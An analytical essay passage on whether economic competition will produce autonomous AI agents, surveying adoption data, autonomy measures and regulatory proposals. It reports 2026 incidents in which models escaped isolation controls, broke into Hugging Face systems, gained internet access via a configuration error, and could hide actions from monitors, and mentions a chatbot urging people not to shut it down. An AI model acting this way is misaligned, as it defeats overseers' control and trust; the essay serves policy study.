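Even if almost every buyer prefers a weak pseudo-agent, somebody may build a stronger one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes partly agreed with Grace that advanced AI need not have a zealous drive for control. But he replied that the more groups build such systems, the more likely it is that one of them will have it. If each of $N$ developers independently has a chance $p$ of building one, the chance of at least one is

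$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1% and there are 100 developers, this probability is about 63%. In that case, what most firms want is a poor guide to what will exist.

The weaker systems might contain the strong one. Byrnes saw a tension in this hope, because people tend to call the weaker systems safe on the grounds that they don't plan far ahead, then rely on them to foresee and block the strong one's plans. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that well-behaved AI would fail to stop a hostile one in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the well-behaved systems with enough power, and the defenders may lack resources. Drexler is more hopeful because he expects bounded services to arrive first, which could give defenders superintelligent planning and surveillance, and far more resources than any single agent.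 The two disagree mainly about whether people would give the defenders those resources in time.

Byrnes's reply is a powerful argument for risk, but it relies less on markets than it seems to. The one strong agent might come from a trading firm, or from a researcher who wants to see whether it can be done. Drexler sees no compelling commercial reason to build a general agent, but he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it, because so many people dream of doing so. On his account, economic competition would supply the tools and make them cheap, and curiosity could then lead someone to build the agent.

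### The missing premise

To get from "agents pay" to a catastrophe, a proponent of the economic-pressure reply needs something like this premise:

*Competition will lead at least one developer to build and deploy a system that searches for new ways to bring about an open-ended outcome, works around the limits that people set on it, and has enough ability and access that neither people nor other AI systems can contain it; and this will happen before the harm done by weaker systems persuades buyers, developers or governments to stop.*

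The premise could be true because some customers want a system that never stops competing, or because training for long tasks produces such a system without anyone asking for it. It's a contingent forecast that future evidence could support or undermine.

| What to watch | Would support the premise | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training for longer tasks | Systems get round limits more often as they manage longer tasks, even after developers train against it | The rate stays flat or falls as tasks get longer |
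| What buyers choose | Firms that give agents open-ended aims and wide access drive out firms that don't | Buyers pay extra for spending caps, narrow tasks and an off switch |
| Early failures | Systems behave well in small trials and fail badly in wide use | Small, costly failures come first, and owners respond by cutting back the agents' powers |
| Defence | Agents that slip out of control outwit the systems monitoring them | Bounded monitoring systems reliably catch stronger agents |

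Several incidents in 2026, in which agents exceeded the limits their developers had set, belong in the first row, though it would take a trend across many models to settle the matter. The number of agents that firms sell doesn't belong in any row, because Grace would also expect a market of a billion holiday-booking agents.

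## What have firms and users adopted so far?

The economic-pressure reply is a forecast, so anyone can compare it with what has happened since. Ben_West (2023) invited readers of an online forum to do so in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, posted eleven years after Karnofsky's critique and a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Karnofsky had said that a tool ought to be the default picture of general AI, while Gwern had said that tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents.

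One reader, JP Addison, judged that both sides were "fairly wrong". A single system had proved useful for far more things than he thought Karnofsky's side would have predicted, yet the new systems were "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him, because he would have expected such general ability to require agency. He became more generous to Karnofsky on rereading him, since the 2012 essay seemed mainly to deny that AI *had* to be an agent, and the AI of 2023 was consistent with that claim. He still thought agents would probably arrive.

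One reader objected that these systems predict humans, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to talk people out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 showed much less agency than he expected from a system able to pass the law school entrance test, and that its testers had needed to coax it into fairly basic initiative. Another reader thought the distinction irrelevant to safety, because an AI that makes better plans than people do is dangerous whether or not it can act on them, and if a laboratory leaves its model unable to act, people on the internet will quickly add that ability. Under a copy of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* on another forum, LessWrong, one commenter credited Karnofsky with half-foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could for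 the economic value.

Kokotajlo thought that AI was heading towards agents by default and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building them. He would count himself "very wrong" if, in five more years, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without humans in the loop or learn as they went along, unless the reason was that people had coordinated to slow down agents.

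His five years end in April 2028, but he has already passed this test. He would fail only if all of those conditions held, and the one about long series of actions doesn't. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of work inside the company, OpenAI reported that its coding agents had completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, some without any human intervention. The test was easy to pass, though, because it concerned only what the best systems can do. Whether agents have become the default depends on what firms and users do with them.

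### Who has adopted agents?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues wrote in *Agentic Inequality* (October 2025) that agents were still not widely deployed. They said that models were increasingly easy to access, but that a working agent also needs software around the model, which was still new and complex and took expertise to set up. Big companies can hire that expertise, and they have moved first.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their employers between 4 May and 8 June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those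 from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at about 22%.

These are the opinions of individuals, and McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI. A company also counts towards the 40% if it is scaling agents in a single function, such as IT, so the figure gives little idea of how much work agents do there. Companies have so far added agents without replacing chatbots, at least by the survey's measure of how many are scaling each tool. Chatbots remain more common, with 47% of all respondents saying their organisations were scaling them across the enterprise, against about 20% for agents.

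The US government's survey gives a much lower figure for AI in general than McKinsey's, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI at their organisations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in any two-week period from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% did. The gap is partly due to the many small firms in the Census sample. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms that used AI, 57% did so in three functions or fewer.

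The Census question covers AI of every kind, so a firm that uses a chatbot to draft its advertisements counts as a user. If about a fifth of American firms use any AI, then no more than about a fifth can be using agents, unless their managers don't think of agents as AI. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "any business function", which includes far more uses, so comparing figures from before and after the change doesn't reliably measure growth.

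Firms' plans suggest steady growth in AI use. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the first half of 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later. In early August, roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest were using AI, according to Dror Poleg's dashboard of the Census data.

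Programmers have moved faster than firms in general. Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. The figure appears in its study of about 400,000 sessions with its own coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with coding agents.

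### Do agents pay?

The reply is that firms will adopt agents because agents are profitable, but the evidence for the profits is weaker than the evidence for the adoption. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their organisation's operating earnings. That is about the same share as in 2025, although many more large firms had begun scaling agents since then. The question covered every kind of AI, so the answers don't show what agents alone earned. One in five respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

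The flat figure fits Bryan's view that firms will have to reorganise first. It also fits the possibility that firms are adopting agents because they hope for profits or fear falling behind, before anyone has shown that the profits exist. That would still be competitive pressure of the kind Tallinn described in 2011, but it would come from expectations that could be mistaken, so it would support a weaker forecast than the claim that agents are more valuable than tools.

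People who build agents are more positive. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025, analysed 86 systems in use or on trial with real users, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. Among those who had evaluated an alternative for the same job, 83% preferred the agent to ordinary software or human labour. They are not neutral judges, and only 39% of the teams evaluated their agent by comparing it with a non-agentic alternative.

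The reasons they gave also qualify Gwern's account of why firms want agents. The most common was increased productivity, at 80%, followed by saving people's time, at 72%. But 66% allowed the agent minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had systems that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. One such system helps medical staff obtain approval from insurers. According to the teams, an agent that takes several minutes over a job like this can still finish about ten times faster than a person, so speed matters to them. But few of these customers need to act as fast as a high-frequency trader, and most could wait for a human check.

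Developers have had disappointments as well. On 2 July 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected, according to a recording reported by Reuters journalists Paul and Rozen in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected* quotes him as saying that their development over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He had restructured the company partly on that expectation. His remark is good evidence against the more optimistic forecasts, because he had good reason to say the opposite. It is weaker evidence against the economic-pressure reply, which doesn't depend on agents improving as fast as one company hoped. His spending, if anything, supports that reply.

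### How much do agents do alone?

A firm that "uses agents" may have handed over a whole job or one step of it. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of the deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance system, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but not which task comes next. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sealed test environment with automatic checks on the results.

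The teams said they had limited their agents on purpose, mostly because they found them unreliable. By Liang's arithmetic, someone who checks the work every ten steps and wants four in five of those ten-step runs to be free of errors is assuming that each step succeeds about 97.8% of the time. Many teams had no good way to measure this rate, and three-quarters of those interviewed had no standard set of test tasks. Some teams gave their agents read-only access. One agent that helps engineers investigate faults writes a report but doesn't change the live system, which makes it nearly a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

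Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The systems they studied also date from 2025. But a sample of enthusiasts, recruited partly at events about agents, would more likely overstate than understate the autonomy of the average deployment.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents available at the end of 2025, based on public information and correspondence with developers. To qualify, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own (uses of outside software, such as running a search or editing a file), change something outside the conversation and handle loosely specified tasks. The index rates autonomy on five levels according to the user's role: operator at level 1, then collaborator,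 consultant, approver and, at level 5, observer.

| Type of product | Number in the index | Typical autonomy | When a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3, with some modes higher | Usually between turns, and before some sensitive actions |
| Agents that operate a web browser | 5 | Levels 4 and 5 | Little chance during a task, though some ask before logging in or paying |
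| Agents for business workflows | 13 | Levels 1 and 2 while a customer designs them, often 3 to 5 once running | Mostly at the design stage |

Not all agents are supervised constantly. Once a company has set up one of those in the bottom row, a new email or a change in a database can start it, and it may finish with nobody involved. The company supervises it in advance by choosing what it may access. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and none for four that run autonomously. They selected products for their agency, so the index can't show how common such products are, and they read the documentation without testing the agents' behaviour.

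Only the companies that run the models can see how people use them at scale, and their figures are self-reported. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell a little as new users arrived. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in less time.

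The program asks for approval of each action unless the user switches this off. Newer users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions don't prove that users are watching carefully, because they also include cases where a user leaves the program alone for half an hour and stops it when she notices it has gone the wrong way.

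Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to classify nearly a million tool calls made by its business customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. One would expect autonomy to come first in roughly this kind of work, which a machine can check and a person can undo. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, so people supervise least closely where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. The sample also counts a busy agent many times, and Anthropic can't see whether a person reviews the result later.

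OpenAI's staff are among the people best placed to let agents work autonomously, because they build the agents and know their faults. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. Yet people had intervened at least once in over half of successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain cases. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

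The two findings are compatible. A researcher who runs four agents at once and corrects each one once an afternoon has delegated a great deal but still supervises them. Gwern's prediction that firms would remove the human has so far come true mainly in a weaker form, with one person doing less on each task and overseeing more tasks.

### What adoption can and cannot prove

The growth of the market for agents supports the forecast but, for the reasons already given, can't settle the conceptual claim that intelligence implies having goals.

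How companies build agents bears more directly on whether intelligence implies agency than how many they sell. Almost all the products in the agent index run on models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which also power ordinary chat assistants. Staufer and colleagues note that a single chat product can range from passively answering questions, at level 1, to acting on websites by itself, at level 4. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their agents by giving an off-the-shelf model instructions, software tools and permissions, without further training. This resembles Karnofsky's two instruction sets, which share their first step.

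So a product's intelligence doesn't determine how much agency it has. A defender of the older view can accept this and reply that the chat window limits only what the model can *do*. The model might still be aiming at something, as in Yudkowsky's example of the patient, and have only words to pursue it with. Sales figures can't rule this out, because they reflect what models are permitted to do, not what they aim at.

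These measures also omit a factor that affects how dangerous a system is. Steps before an intervention, minutes of uninterrupted work and the five levels of autonomy all measure how little a person is involved, but none measures how widely the system searches for ways to reach its goal. The breadth of that search separates Grace's weak pseudo-agents from her mining empire. A browser agent that buys a train ticket unsupervised is at the top of the autonomy scale, though its goal is very limited. In one group of tool calls in Anthropic's data, agents were trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, which is closer to an open-ended goal, although the company couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

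The evidence is also ambiguous about whether firms will keep supervising agents closely. Pan and colleagues think supervision could last as a deliberate design choice, while Anthropic argues that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells the models, but its evidence deserves some weight. Among its own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A team that checks an agent's work because it makes mistakes will check less often as the mistakes become rarer, as Gwern would predict, but a hospital or bank that checks because the law holds somebody responsible has no such reason to stop. Many of the teams in the 2025 interviews gave reliability as their reason for supervising, so their caution is weak evidence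 that firms will still want human supervision when agents are much better.

Training may eventually make the two uses of one model harder to distinguish if developers reward their main models for finishing long jobs and sell the same models as chat assistants. A survey would still correctly count the customer as a chatbot user.

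## If agency is a choice, can its use be restricted?

A rule against agentic AI is coherent if developers could obey it and still build highly intelligent systems. If intelligence entailed agency, any sufficiently intelligent system would be an agent. Developers could then comply only by building less intelligent systems, so the rule would amount to a cap on intelligence. If a system can be highly intelligent without being an agent, legislators can restrict agency separately.

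Coherence is a low standard. A coherent rule can be foolish, do more harm than it prevents, or fail, as America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s did when bootleggers defeated it. A rule restricting agency can also be coherent even if intelligence and agency aren't perfectly separable. If Gwern is right that acting makes a system more intelligent, a developer who obeys the rule gives up some intelligence, but that doesn't make the rule contradictory.

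A proponent who argues from economic pressure therefore has to accept that restricting agents makes sense as a policy, even if she thinks it would fail. If she also thinks that training produces agency nobody asked for, she will want the restrictions to cover training.

OpenAI proposed a limit on intelligence in 2026 and, separately, imposed a limit on action. On 30 November its leaders called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They suggested using perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other tests. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came at position $i$, then over $N$ pieces

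$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictors score lower. A rule that set a minimum perplexity would limit the predictive part of intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it would restrict a system that only makes forecasts as much as one that runs a company.

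A perplexity limit could also miss much of what makes an agent effective. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch. Reinforcement learning gave DeepSeek's R1 gains of this kind, so a developer could train a predictor into a much better agent without exceeding the limit. That may be partly why OpenAI also wants other tests, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can monitor what a model does.

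In the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. The pause temporarily removed one way the models could act on their intelligence but did not reduce that intelligence.

### Proposals that keep the intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks) as separate properties. He reads the initials of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as standing for all three together, and he wants governments to prevent systems that combine them at or above the level of the best humans. He uses "Tool AI" for anything that lacks at least one of the three. This is broader than the usual meaning, since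 it includes a self-driving car that acts all day but can only drive.

Aguirre also writes that AGI would "by its very nature, have goals, agency". He makes agency part of the definition of AGI but not of intelligence, so this claim avoids the problem that Karnofsky complained about in Omohundro, though it sounds similar. Aguirre advises building things that the definition of AGI doesn't cover. He also accepts much of the economic-pressure reply. He thinks the economic incentives of a few huge companies drive the race, but that AGI is still "far from inevitable".

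He proposes four measures:

- Governments would require developers to count and report the computing they use to train and run AI.
- Law, and security features built into specialised chips, would put hard caps on that computing.
- Developers of systems with high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence would face strict liability for harm, meaning liability without proof of fault. Developers of more limited systems would have a safe harbour from it.
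- Regulation would come in tiers, with the most capable systems needing extensive guarantees of safety before anyone developed or deployed them.

Half of this list is about computing, which bears on intelligence more than on agency. Computing is an attractive target because it can be measured and only a handful of companies make the chips, whereas nobody can measure autonomy. But DeepSeek turned a predictor into a reasoner cheaply, so a cap on training would do little to stop someone from turning a predictor already under the cap into an agent.

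Strict liability targets the combination of all three properties, which is easy to assemble after a system is sold. Suppose a company sells a legal research assistant that is general and very intelligent but waits for instructions. A customer writes ten lines of code that send the assistant's suggestions straight to her email account and her bank. All three properties are now present, but the customer combined them, and the developer stayed inside the safe harbour. A court could hold the customer liable, but she probably couldn't pay for a catastrophe.

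In their 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues list three things a developer can limit in an agent: what it knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. Narrow knowledge makes the agent a specialist, a small scope of action limits the damage it can do, and a short planning horizon makes elaborate plots harder. Of these, only narrowing its knowledge reduces its intelligence. Their own design keeps the knowledge broad and removes the pursuit of goals. They don't call for a ban on agents, and would use the Scientist AI to screen the actions of any agents society builds despite the risks.

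A planning horizon would be the hardest of these to inspect. A developer can show that it trained a system on one-day tasks, but the system may be able to carry a plan from one day to the next if it can leave notes for itself. A list of permissions is easier to check, since an inspector can read it in an afternoon.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face went further in a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They graded systems by how much control the model has over what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which function to run, and then whether the program continues. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that developers should not build systems at the highest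 level.

An engineer can apply this scale by reading the program. But coding agents, which write and run code, are now ordinary products, so a legislator would have to specify which constraints keep a system below the top level. Like other measures of autonomy, the scale also leaves out how widely a system searches for ways to reach its goal.

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) shares the forecast made by proponents of the economic-pressure reply that agents will become ubiquitous and the only uncertainty is when. He still sees a role for law, and draws on the economic theory of principals and agents and the common law of agency, which both deal with people who act on behalf of others.

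Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from an investment of $100,000. She hasn't said which websites it may use, what it must tell her, when it must ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. Instructions to a human worker can leave the same gaps, and the traditional remedies are to reward good work, watch the worker and go to court. Kolt argues that these may fail with AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that no supervisor can follow. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

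Kolt's approach limits the terms on which people use agents, but not how many agents there are or how capable they become. That may be enough for a market full of Grace's weak pseudo-agents, but not if one developer built a system that pursued control, because such a system might leave nobody able to enforce a court's judgment.

### Six kinds of rule, and how to get round them

These proposals draw on a small stock of instruments. For each, somebody has to measure something and somebody has to check the measurement.

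| Kind of rule | What an inspector would measure | Who could check | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a level of autonomy | How far the system runs without a person | A regulator, from tests and documents | Add a token approval step, or split the job among several systems |
| Licence | Whether a developer's or operator's safeguards meet a standard | The licensing body | Call the product an assistant, or operate from another country |
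| Limits on tools, accounts and money | What the software has permission to reach | Banks, websites and employers, from their own records | Share a password, or let the agent find a way in |
| Required human approval | Which steps waited for a person | An auditor reading the logs | Click "yes" without looking |
| Liability | The harm, and whose system caused it | Courts | Make the agent hard to trace, or own too little to pay |
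| Limits on training | What earned reward, with how much computing and in what surroundings | Inspectors inside the laboratory | Train somewhere else, or keep poor records |

A ban on autonomy above a certain level would have to apply to settings, because a single product in the agent index can range from level 1 to level 4, and the user changes the level by ticking a box. If the ban applied only to makers, it would not cover the user's choice of setting, but enforcing it against users would require monitoring millions of screens.

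Requiring human approval for every step is less strict than it sounds. If an agent takes 3,000 steps in an afternoon, checking them at ten seconds each would take more than eight hours, so the reviewer will approve them in batches or stop reading. A better rule would require approval only for the few steps that matter, such as payments and deletions. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists recommended safeguards for agents in *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026). They include human approval for higher-risk actions only, fewer privileges, controlled access to tools, logging and continuous monitoring.

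Unlike with the other rules, someone outside the system enforces limits on accounts and money. A bank can refuse to pay without knowing whether the agent wants anything or how clever it is. This makes access the most practical thing to restrict in ordinary commerce, as long as the agent can't grant itself access.

Liability depends on knowing whose agent did the damage, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how hard that could become. In its 2030 scenario, someone at home taps "yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' systems and sends out a cluster of cheap agents to examine the router and the neighbours' access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's. The cheap agents no longer exist, and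 nobody claims the one that approved the change.

Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out lasting AI actors with stable goals so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It would sign every action with a digital certificate traceable to its owners. Since AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, those running an A-corp would take care not to lose its assets in a lawsuit.

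Arbel and colleagues rely here on the instrumental convergence thesis to make agents behave. This is ingenious, but it gives agents property to lose, whereas a limit on accounts and money is meant to keep property away from them. It also works best on agents that care about resources over the long run, which are the agents the risk argument is about. The threat of losing its assets wouldn't deter a weak pseudo-agent that books holidays. For that system, the scheme would work only through the link to a human owner, and a registry of owners might do nearly as well.

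### What governments had done by late 2026

The European Union regulates agents without naming them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category under the Act, the EU's main law on AI, but its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Three sets of rules matter most:

- The Act forbids harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, so a developer may have to design an agent to avoid both.
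- Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content.
- Agents that the Act classes as high-risk will face further safety requirements, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028.

A different provision treats agency as distinct from general ability. A general-purpose model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether officials classify it as posing "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The developer must then consider the model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use when managing risk. So in the EU, agency can add to a company's duties, but the law does not limit how much agency a model may have. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has sought outside help in evaluating their safety and security.

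China has gone further towards a policy specifically for agents. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines on them. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents the guidelines as a way to both standardise and promote agents. According to Hogan Lovells, they separate decisions the user makes, decisions an agent makes with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. This is close to the selective approval that a sensible reviewer would want, and it shows that a regulator can write rules about degrees of agency without mentioning intelligence.

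But the Chinese authorities want agents to be widely used. Their guidelines serve a target of 70% adoption for smart terminals and AI agents by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development* (2026). *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes the guidelines as high-level opinions that prepare for a dedicated framework, so their effect will depend largely on rules still to come.

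Singapore had published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a University of Hong Kong note, contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one, which sets priorities for 19 settings, including energy, healthcare, education and the courts.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. A lawsuit like this needs no definition of an agent and no threshold, but it comes after the event. It was possible here partly because OpenAI is a large company that had admitted what its systems did, whereas the FBI in the story about the router had neither a large company to pursue nor an admission.

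### Where the word "deployment" fails

The worst known incidents of 2026 happened before the agents involved went on sale, but most people who talk about restricting agents have in mind rules on what a company's agent may do for its customers.

In July, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to test the full extent of their ability to attack computer systems. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They also hacked four services that OpenAI didn't name, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The model that drove most of this was only ever meant for internal use. On 20 September, a different research model, still in training, used a configuration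 error to get limited access to the internet.

A rule about agents for customers would have missed both incidents, since there were no customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. By this division, the models were still at the research stage, so a rule about "deployment" would have missed the incidents even if it had covered the company's own staff. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap, since it generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

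"Deployment" could have a broader meaning. If agentic deployment means putting a system to use with the power to act, then an engineer who gives a model a command line and a network connection for an afternoon's test has deployed it. A legislator who wanted to cover the July and September incidents could drop the word and base the rule, for any system at any stage, on whether software carries out its outputs and what that software can reach. Such a rule would cover a customer's booking agent, an employee's coding agent, a security test and most reinforcement learning in which a model runs code, but not a model that only answers questions.

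This would reach much further into laboratories than the advocates of customer rules seem to expect. They could reply that most ordinary harm will come from products, because customers use far more agents than researchers do, and in far more places, and they would probably be right. But the most capable systems exist inside laboratories for months before anyone can buy them, and people worried about catastrophe have most reason to care about those systems.

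OpenAI itself has asked for rules at the earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", the sort of evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. The company admitted that making one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, and calls safety cases an aspiration.

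### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable systems twice in three months. In August it said it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold then, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

The second pause followed the incident of 20 September and lasted 11 days. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and also stopped running them with tools. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

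Both pauses confirm that a developer can restrict agency, because OpenAI could identify and stop the runs that gave a model the power to act. They also show how such a restriction weakens. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their research environments. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that the agents had found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It said they had not found a route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, and that it had fixed what they found.

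Intelligence and agency are easy to separate in theory, but a more intelligent system is still harder to restrict to a short list of permissions. A rule that limits only access has to get stricter as models improve. Removing the pursuit of goals in training, as Bengio and his colleagues propose, would avoid this problem, but nobody has done it with a system this powerful. According to ITHome's Chinese report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has added a quicker way to intervene, a "control room" that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, which helps if somebody notices the problem in time.

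InfoCom reports that Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that it said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Delaying pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, holds back intelligence but does not stop existing models from acting. OpenAI's pauses mainly held back the training and use that involve acting. Someone who agrees with Barak that the predictor supplies nearly all the capability could see Anthropic's delay as the more basic measure, but someone who thinks the danger lies in goals would prefer OpenAI's pauses.

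Both companies decided for themselves when to stop, and OpenAI decided when it was safe to start again. Outside checks so far have been partial. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said in October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

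On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine models during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. The claims they will examine include that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but not just because a finding is unwelcome, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced the company to do it. He also argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

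Inspectors enforcing a rule about training would need at least this much access, without depending on an invitation from the company.

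## What would a restriction cost, and would competition defeat it?

Even if inspectors had all the access they needed, a restriction on AI agents could be a mistake. A country that forbids the agents gives up what they would have produced, and it may get little safety in return if firms abroad build them anyway. So a proponent of the economic-pressure reply can accept that a restriction is coherent but object that it costs too much or that rivals would defeat it.

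### What agents would be worth

Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, has estimated the cost. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two imagined futures. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work. In "Agent World", AI systems can do the work themselves at least as well as people can, and can be copied. Output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, technology $A$ and labour. In Tool World, labour means the human workforce $L_H$. In Agent World it also includes $L_{AI}$ agents, each worth $\omega$ human workers:

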